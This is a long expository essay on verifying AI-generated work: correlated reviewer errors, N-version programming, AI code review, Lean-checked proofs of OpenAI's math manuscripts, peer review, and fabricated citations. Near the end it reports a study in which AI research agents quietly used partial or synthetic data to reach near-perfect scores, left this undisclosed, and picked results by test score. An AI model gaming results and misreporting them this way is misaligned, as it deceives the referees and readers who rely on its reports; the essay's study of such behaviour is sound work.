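Suppose that two reviewers each miss a flaw with probability m, and that their misses have correlation r. Then

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m).

The formula follows from scoring a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The chance that both miss is then the average product of the two scores. By the definition of correlation, that average is m² plus r times the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), so the second term is r·m(1 − m).

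The table shows the result for two reviewers who each miss 30 percent of flaws.

| Correlation r | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

When two reviewers each miss 30 percent of flaws, 9 percent of flaws get past both if their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), and 19.5 percent do if r = 0.5. The second reviewer still catches 70 percent of all flaws when tested alone, but at r = 0.5 it catches only 35 percent of those the first missed. A reviewer that missed 65 percent of all flaws, independently of the first, would be just as useful as a second check, because 0.3 × 0.65 is also 19.5 percent.

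Two reviewers' errors can correlate even if they share no training, because some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, if half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones, each misses 30 percent overall. Two reviewers working separately would both miss 1 percent of the easy flaws and 25 percent of the hard ones, or 13 percent of all flaws, which gives a correlation (r) of about 0.19. Shared training or a shared misreading of the requirements would raise the correlation further.

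When a model reviews its own code, the relevant figures are in the last column of the table. The model has already let through any flaw in that code while writing it, so its success rate on flaws in general is weak evidence of whether it will catch that flaw in review.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers argued about this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, a majority will very rarely be wrong at once. The idea was in use by the 1980s, when the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs in its slat and flap control system.

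Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to determine from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program.

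Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level. Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people working separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. One of their examples was the treatment of boundary conditions, where a mistake can make a program wrongly refuse a refund on day 30.

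Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming. They considered 200 acceptance test cases too few and thought a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

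Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because some of their own programs had failed on the same inputs due to faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The critics had never tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA group that included one of those critics ran such a test on programs developed by a method close to the one UCLA favoured, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

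Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow question, but they concluded only that independence had failed for their programs. Their figures show that voting still made the system much more reliable, though far less so than the independence model predicted. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had been equally reliable and had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about 1.5. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

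### How often models make the same mistake

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance cases. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

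Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line. A reviewer that made the same mistake would approve the code.

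Voting also helped here, with groups of three failing on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), so their result depends less on one specification. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 percent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30 percent. Using different models therefore helps, but the programs' failures are still far from independent.

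Models also share errors outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but this suggests that the remaining mistakes may be harder for another model to catch. When models in the study graded other models, they overstated the accuracy of weaker ones because they marked shared mistakes as correct. This problem is separate from any preference that models have for their own output.

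*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in a different study. A surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so it would be a mistake to use 0.77 as r in the formula for two code reviewers. A software team needs the correlation between misses in code review, which none of these measurements gives.

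### When an AI reviewer helps

Even so, there is a good case for AI reviewers. They don't tire, so they apply the same procedure to the last file of the day as to the first. That matters more as changes grow, and 67 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their pull requests had become larger. Agents also find real faults. In Zhong and colleagues' data, agents made 33,019 code suggestions about defects and people made 616. Projects adopted a smaller share of the agents' suggestions, but that still came to about 5,500 defect fixes, compared with about 330 from people. These counts exaggerate the difference because people attach replacement code to far fewer of their comments, and some of the faults might have been found anyway. Still, the agents probably found many that a busy reviewer would have missed.

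Review also has an advantage over voting, because one reviewer who spots a flaw can be enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote discarded right answers that only a minority of models gave. A reviewer, by contrast, can investigate a single objection.

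AI review works only if someone can easily tell good objections from bad ones. A third of answered comments were invalid, so adding five more agents could make a useful warning harder to find. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend giving agents narrow jobs, such as looking for security flaws. Lin and colleagues trained small models, with moderate success, to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a project could hide them. Such a filter could also hide sound but unwelcome advice, since 42 percent of the rejected comments were technically valid.

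The AI reviewer also needs to work out the correct behavior differently from the AI that wrote the code. Using a different product may not be enough, because two products can run on the same model. A different model is better, but two models given the same ambiguous sentence about a refund window may well misread it in the same way. Giving the reviewer the shop's written policy, or past refunds that staff approved, would probably help more than changing the model.

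Finally, people have to keep reading the code that the agent approves. In the LeadDev survey, 74 percent said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That catches false alarms, but not flaws the tool missed. If a person misses 30 percent of flaws and an agent independently misses 50 percent, 15 percent get past both. But if the person comes to trust the agent and starts missing 60 percent, 30 percent get past both, and the project is no safer than it was without the agent.

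A team could compare its own reviewers by testing them on known defects. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a controlled benchmark that would put such defects into realistic pull requests and compare reviewers that use the same model that wrote the code, a related model or an independent one. Records of real failures would also help, but only 22 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production.

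## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an AI model that it had not released. The papers report progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Some problems have several papers. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and separate papers that directly prove some of its best-known consequences. A referee who spent one week on each of the 722 papers would need about fourteen years.

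OpenAI warned in the notes accompanying the collection that the papers were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." An unformalized result has no proof written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had been stricter in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each result.

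The warning proved correct within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on October 7 because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

Five weeks later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard still counted three withdrawals. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he noted that none of the three papers had come with Lean code. About 400 papers in the release had none, so OpenAI had withdrawn less than 1 percent of the papers that nobody had checked by computer. The model may rarely make serious mistakes, or few people may have read the papers closely, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

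### One wrong sign

One of the withdrawn papers, dated September 18, is titled *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*. An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut that polynomial equations can describe. An eightfold has eight dimensions, counted in complex numbers. Mathematicians study such a shape through its cohomology classes, which roughly record how it wraps around itself. Some of these classes, called algebraic, come from smaller shapes inside the large one that polynomial equations can also describe.

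The Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, predicts that every class with a certain kind of symmetry is algebraic, meaning that smaller shapes produce it. Weil classes have the symmetry, but those shapes are hard to find, so they are a natural test of the conjecture. *Cycles on abelian 2n-folds of Weil type from secant sheaves* (2025), which predates the OpenAI release, proved that Weil classes are algebraic for certain sixfolds and deduced the same for all fourfolds of Weil type. Eightfolds were the next case in order of dimension.

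One wrong sign can invalidate a paper like this. As a toy example, suppose a construction is supposed to produce exactly the class the author wants, but two unwanted terms appear along the way, each equal to 5. If one has a plus sign and the other a minus sign, they cancel. If both have a plus sign, 10 is left over, and the construction produces some other class. Every later page may then be correctly reasoned but about the wrong object. Referees often read the overall strategy closely and skim the routine algebra, so they could easily miss the error.

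The two dependent papers started from the construction, so their arguments failed with it, even if they contained no other errors. Reading those two papers alone would not have revealed the problem. An AI that writes hundreds of papers in a few weeks may well reuse its own results before anyone outside has examined them, and one mistake can then spread to several papers. The withdrawn papers don't prove the claim about eightfolds, but it could still be true.

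People make such mistakes too. Terasoma (2002), in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, claimed a result about closely related objects but withdrew it ten days later because of a fatal mistake. The new abstract read "Please forget our result!!" Refereed papers also contain errors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing one large theorem, though all were minor and correctable.

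### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write exact definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he uses Lean mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics. Mathlib has more than 200,000 theorems, according to *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

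A person or an AI writes the statement of a theorem and then a proof. The proof often consists of short commands, such as one to simplify an equation, which Lean expands into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks the chain. It accepts a step only if the step follows, by a fixed rule, from an assumption of the theorem, a definition, a basic axiom or something already proved. It also confirms that the chain ends at the stated theorem.

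Take the theorem that if an integer n is even, then n + 2 is even. "Even" means equal to twice some integer, so the assumption supplies an integer k with n = 2k. The proof continues:

n + 2 = 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1).

This is twice an integer, so n + 2 is even. If the author had written 2(k − 1) instead, a human reader might have missed the error, because that is also twice an integer. The kernel would reject the line, because 2(k − 1) is 2k − 2, not 2k + 2. A faithful formal version of the paper on eightfolds would have failed in the same way at the line with the wrong sign.

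The kernel is the only part of this process that has to be right for the steps to be right. The commands, and the AI that chose them, can be unreliable because the kernel independently checks each step and rejects bad ones. Even an author with bad motives gains nothing by hiding a false step in a Lean proof. In code review, by contrast, the reviewer has to worry about carelessness, sandbagging and sabotage.

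But the kernel itself can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of one that could make it accept an invalid proof. One defence is to run a proof through a second kernel written by someone else, and de Moura invites people in his slides to build their own kernels and submit them to a public site. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separately written checkers might sometimes fail on the same inputs, but an invalid proof would have to exploit a fault in both to be accepted.

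Checking a formal proof can also require a powerful computer. In September 2026, Anthropic had AI agents write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Buzzard to look at it. His computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. The check is the same for everyone who runs it, but a mathematician without such a machine would have to trust someone else's result.

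### A checked theorem can be the wrong theorem

A proof that passes the kernel establishes the statement written in Lean, but that statement may not mean what the paper claims. Small conventions can greatly change its meaning.

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lean requires subtraction of two natural numbers to always return a natural number, so it returns 0 when the true answer would be negative. For example, 3 − 5 = 0.

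Suppose a company wants to prove that its billing function never leaves it owing money to a member. It writes c for the member's charges and r for the refunds, both as natural numbers, and states that c − r ≥ 0 for all c and r. Lean accepts a proof immediately. But a member with $3 of charges and $5 of refunds is owed $2, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. It is true only because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the company had used integers, the statement would have been false and no proof would have compiled.

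| Statement, for all a and b | With Lean's natural numbers | With integers |
|---|---|---|
| a − b ≥ 0 | **true** | false, since 3 − 5 = −2 |
| (a − b) + b = a | false, since (3 − 5) + 5 = 5 | **true** |
| If a − b = 0, then a = b | false, since 3 − 5 = 0 | **true** |

Mistakenly writing natural numbers instead of integers is much more dangerous in the first row than in the other two, because it produces a true statement that is easy to prove and nearly worthless. In the second and third rows, the same mistake makes the statement false, and the author will discover the error when every attempt at a proof fails.

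Buzzard gives an example of the harmless kind. Someone might formalize Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. To fix it, the author has to add that a, b and c are positive.

A theorem's assumptions need the same attention. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number below 0 is prime, because there are no such numbers. A research theorem may have a dozen assumptions that conflict in a less obvious way, in which case it applies to nothing. A good test is to ask for an example that meets all the assumptions at once. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A reader can have Lean list the axioms and gaps a theorem depends on, and should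 do so before trusting the theorem.

Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. Mathlib doesn't yet contain all the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, and when Buzzard wrote, a proposed formal statement of it depended on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. Axiom's largest project was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter for its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and they include most of the sporadic groups, which fit no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

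He argued that the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code had proved it. That is a reasonable argument for a classification, because if the code had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would compile. The argument is weaker when a mistake would make a theorem easier to prove. If a definition also covered groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would still be true but would classify less.

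A Lean version doesn't help much if the same model wrote both it and the paper, as in OpenAI's August release. If the model misunderstood a definition in the paper, it may well repeat the mistake in Lean, like the coding agent whose tests matched its misreading of the refund rule. A person still has to compare the Lean statement with a source that the AI didn't write. Engineers who use formal methods for rail signalling face the same task with their safety requirements.

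### How many manuscripts have formal proofs

Around 45 percent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, according to Buzzard's November 2026 count. The count includes any paper with Lean code, whatever the code proves.

He also counted by theorem, which is more informative. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard called impressive in its own right, but it isn't the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression was that the company had published before finishing some of the formal proofs and had included what it had.

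That leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. If each belonged to a different paper, they would cover 35 percent of the collection. Quanta Magazine said that formal proofs accompanied about a third of the results, but it didn't explain how it counted. *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge on a whole family of papers if the collection contains a formalization for that family, so readers can't tell from the badge which of those papers a computer has checked.

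Even the 252 have not all been fully checked. Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code, beginning with whether the Lean statement matches the paper's and whether the code compiles. For many of the papers, nobody had yet answered all four. He had no reason to expect failures and thought people just hadn't gotten around to checking. Answering his questions is easy compared with refereeing a proof, and would probably settle whether most of these papers are correct.

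### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

In late October, OpenAI announced another batch of results, as Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reported on October 27. One was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Yang and Mills wrote down the original type of theory in 1954. Physicists now use its quantum version to describe the strong nuclear force, and had calculated with it successfully for decades without a proof that it existed as a consistent mathematical object.

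OpenAI gave this proof to five outside experts before publishing it. David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) chaired the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the million-dollar prize problem that requires such a proof. The committee's task also included results about other parts of particle physics, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

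The committee spent little effort on the steps of the formal proof. In its second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), dated November 3, it said it was comparing the definitions and the statement of the problem in Lean with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version corresponded to the proof in ordinary language. That proof ran to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

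In their fourth statement, of November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, a proof that some animal has four legs and a tail doesn't prove that horses exist, because the animal could be a dog. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

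As with the billing theorem about c − r, the statement is true and correctly proved but establishes less than its readers think. The kernel could not have found this fault. A programmer who knew Lean well but not much physics could not have found it either, because the reviewer had to know which properties distinguish Yang–Mills theory from related theories.

By November 25, about a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee had checked and reported on this first submission. That was quick for such a difficult result, and the formal proof surely helped, because five people could hardly have verified 1,147 pages line by line in that time. It was still slow compared with the rate at which OpenAI was producing results. Few of the 722 manuscripts would need five eminent experts for a month, but each needs someone who knows the subject well enough to notice a weak theorem.

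The committee also complained that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this, because citations don't affect whether a theorem is valid, but missing credit affects the careers and funding of the people who did the earlier work. Mathematicians had already anticipated the problem in June 2026, when an international group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the declaration listed missing attribution among five risks, along with proofs that look convincing but contain an almost invisible error.

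The committee kept the proof private while it worked, and Lausson reported on November 5 that mathematicians were pressing it to publish. They had good reason, because thousands of readers might find a fault sooner than a committee of five, and nobody outside could assess the announcement without the proof. Douglas and colleagues answered that the weak theorem and the missing credits showed the value of a short, fixed delay, such as the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds papers. Without a delay, readers would have received a famous result with no account of what it did and didn't establish.

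But they accepted that a group shouldn't set the rules it applies, and said that physicists should decide on a policy together. Until then, they would stop delaying releases. On November 25, they published all the remaining material they had from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. OpenAI had done much the same in October, when it published everything with a warning but didn't include a list of known problems.

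### Whether a checked proof is enough

Mathematicians disagree about how much a formal proof is worth when nobody understands it well. They can't verify every result their own work depends on, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and argues that formal proofs remove it, because mathematicians can build on a checked result wherever it was published. This advantage is even greater for AI-written papers, because polish and reputation are poor guides to their quality.

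For some purposes, knowing that a result is true is enough. One paper in the October release proves that it is NP-hard to approximate the Vertex Cover problem within any fixed factor below two. Designers of fast algorithms do not need to read the proof to know that they should stop looking for a better guarantee. But a researcher who wants to know whether the same method works on a different problem has to understand the proof.

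The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which began before AI could do this kind of work, gives some support to both sides. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help formalizing a theorem of his about which he still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, another set of slides by de Moura, the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding it". So people can establish that a proof is right before they fully understand it. But the work also produced a simpler proof, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant in finding a way through a jungle. People had to work through the argument in detail to formalize it, and they gained some understanding by doing so.

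AI removes most of that effort. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Experts had understood that proof since the 1990s, so they lost little when AI formalized it quickly. For the October manuscripts, the proof, the paper and the Lean code may all exist before anyone has thought the argument through.

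Seven Lean experts, including Buzzard and Commelin, responded to the release in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They favour a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, which they think would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. If thousands of theorems depend on definitions that nobody has read, one slightly wrong definition could make many of them weaker than they appear, and correcting it would mean redoing the proofs that used it. Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine described the result as riddled with errors.

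Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, quoted in Quanta Magazine, expects mechanical reasoning to change what mathematics is as well as how people do it, and says that mathematicians will have to renegotiate this among themselves. Checked proofs may be nearly all that mathematics needs if its aim is a stock of reliable theorems, but a proof that nobody can follow is at best a starting point if the aim is for people to understand why the theorems are true.

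The case for relying on formally proved results is stronger than critics of formal proof tend to acknowledge. A sound kernel checks 1,147 pages of reasoning more reliably than any referee, and people have always used theorems whose proofs they couldn't follow. They still need to understand what a theorem states, though. The Yang–Mills committee could leave checking the steps to a computer, but its members needed to know a great deal of physics to see that the theorem was too weak.

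Formal checking is also becoming cheap enough that authors have less excuse for skipping it. Taylor has published instructions that he says let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. A mathematician who does this already understands the argument and uses Lean to catch slips, which avoids most of the difficulties with AI-written proofs. OpenAI had the means to check the paper on eightfolds this way before posting it.

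## AI-written papers and reports before referees and clients

Most research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so checking it depends on people reading it. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to a few referees, who are usually researchers with skills similar to the author's. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah note in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) that journals and conferences mostly evaluate the final manuscript, and only sometimes the accompanying code. Referees seldom see the raw data, and they don't see the analyses the author tried and dropped.

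Editors ask referees whether the methods are sound and whether the results support the conclusions. For a clinical trial that assigns patients to treatments by chance, *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* tells referees to check that the assignment was random and concealed, that the groups were similar at the start, and that the researchers followed up enough of the patients. A referee has to answer these questions from the author's account. If the author writes that a computer assigned the patients at random, the referee can ask for more detail but can't observe the assignment.

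### How many planted errors referees find

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of them. The researchers also varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, but neither made a significant difference. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

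*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had little effect. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to 2022, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7, but these figures come from a single trial.

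A referee who finds 2.58 of nine errors misses 71 percent of them. If such referees missed errors independently, 51 percent of errors would get past two referees and 36 percent would get past three. The real figures are probably higher, because referees tend to find the same errors. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, referees most often spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how the trial assigned patients to groups. They were particularly poor at noticing errors about the context of the study.

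These averages make peer review look somewhat worse than it is, since one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper and a referee who has found two may stop looking. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't reject it. But a rejected paper can go to another journal with most of its errors still in it.

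Both experiments took place long before language models could write papers. They also tested referees on errors that a careful reader could in principle find in the manuscript.

### References to papers that don't exist

A language model can cite an article that doesn't exist, giving it a plausible title, a real researcher's name and page numbers. An invented reference like this should be the easiest error to find, because anyone can search for the title.

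Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues counted such references in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they scanned 2.5 million papers from an open-access biomedical archive, published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their automated system could check 97.1 million references. It looked for each one in four databases, including Google Scholar, according to ThePrint. It identified 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, using an AI model to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as a shortened title.

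In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a rate of one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers grew about tenfold in three years. News reports often mention a twelvefold rise from 2023 to 2025, which presumably counts references rather than papers.

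The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The timing suggests these tools may have contributed, but Practical Neurology notes that the audit couldn't determine the cause of any particular fake, and that deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell bogus papers) are also possible causes. The researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fake, but not how many fakes they missed. They also left out references without a PubMed identifier, so books and reports probably went largely unchecked. Topaz called the figures underestimates.

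One paper in 277 is still a small share, and a paper with an invented reference may have good data. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that 2,564 of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. It is more worrying that the affected papers passed peer review and that journals later corrected or retracted only 1.6 percent of them, never because of the references. They included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use when they write treatment guidelines. Referees who don't look up a title probably haven't checked whether the real references support the paper's claims either.

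### A paper in half an hour

A paper can also mislead even when every reference is real and every calculation is right. In *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, Barnett and Spick (2026) report that they used AI agents to produce a plausible new paper in about 30 minutes, without anyone having to think of the hypothesis or interpret the results. They are most concerned about large public health datasets, such as UK Biobank and a long-running American nutrition survey. Paper mills already work through these datasets one combination of variables at a time. Barnett and Spick estimate that mass-produced papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one for some datasets.

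Suppose a dataset records 50 habits and 40 diseases, which makes 2,000 pairs. Even if no habit were connected to any disease, about 100 pairs would pass the usual test of statistical significance, which wrongly passes about one unconnected pair in 20. An agent could write a paper about each of the 100. A referee who receives one of these papers sees a large sample, a standard method and a significant result, and has no way of knowing about the 1,900 pairs that showed nothing.

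Someone who compares many papers may notice patterns that a referee reading only one can't. Rock-Torcivia describes how James Heathers, who investigates errors in published research, found the same few oddities in about 200 papers about patient data. One was "Kolmogorovor", a misspelling of the mathematician Kolmogorov's name. Heathers suspects that a paper mill sold variants of one paper.

Barnett and Spick suggest requiring researchers to register a protocol, a public plan of their analysis, before they get access to open data. A registered plan would show whether the author had one question or 2,000. But they expect fraudsters to register thousands of plans, and they think little will change while universities and funders reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. Some publishers now automatically reject papers based on certain open datasets, which also shuts out careful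 researchers who use the same data.

### What the finished paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that carry out a machine-learning study and write it up. Systems like these have already had papers accepted at conferences and workshops, with varying amounts of human help. The researchers invented a task that the models couldn't have seen in training. Each system had to develop a method for learning a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes, such as "accept the row if it has exactly three triangles".

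In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the "accept" and "reject" labels in the test data. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80 or 70 percent. A much higher score would be a sign that the system had trained on the test answers or otherwise broken the protocol.

Neither system trained on the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100 percent in three of its 20 runs and 97.48 percent in a fourth. In these runs, it used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. The finished papers sometimes didn't disclose this, so a referee would have seen only the excellent result. Agent Laboratory also used partial or generated data in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of those runs, it logged that synthetic data would make training or prototyping faster. Luo and colleagues attribute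 the behaviour to internal feedback that favours quick ways of getting a high score.

They also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. The usual practice is to compare methods on validation data and save the test data for one final measurement, because choosing a method by its test score makes that score overstate how well the method works. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent.

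Finally, Luo and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with the system's code and logs.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
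| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | **80.0%** |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Only the best test result reported | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | **74.0%** |

Human experts might have done better with the papers than this AI auditor did, but some of the flaws may have left no trace in the papers. For the projects in which test data had leaked into training, the researchers had planted the flaw by altering the code and logs. That makes the low score for papers alone less surprising, and suggests that better referees wouldn't help much with such a paper.

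With logs and code, the auditor caught 78 percent of the flawed projects but also flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers were flawed, it would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound papers, and somebody would have to investigate all 348. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research, which seems well worth doing because an AI system can save a complete record with almost no effort. They acknowledge that their method may miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

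### A report for the Australian government

Reports that companies write for clients often don't go to outside referees. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. The department wanted independent advice on whether the underlying system worked as intended. It accepted Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, and published it that month.

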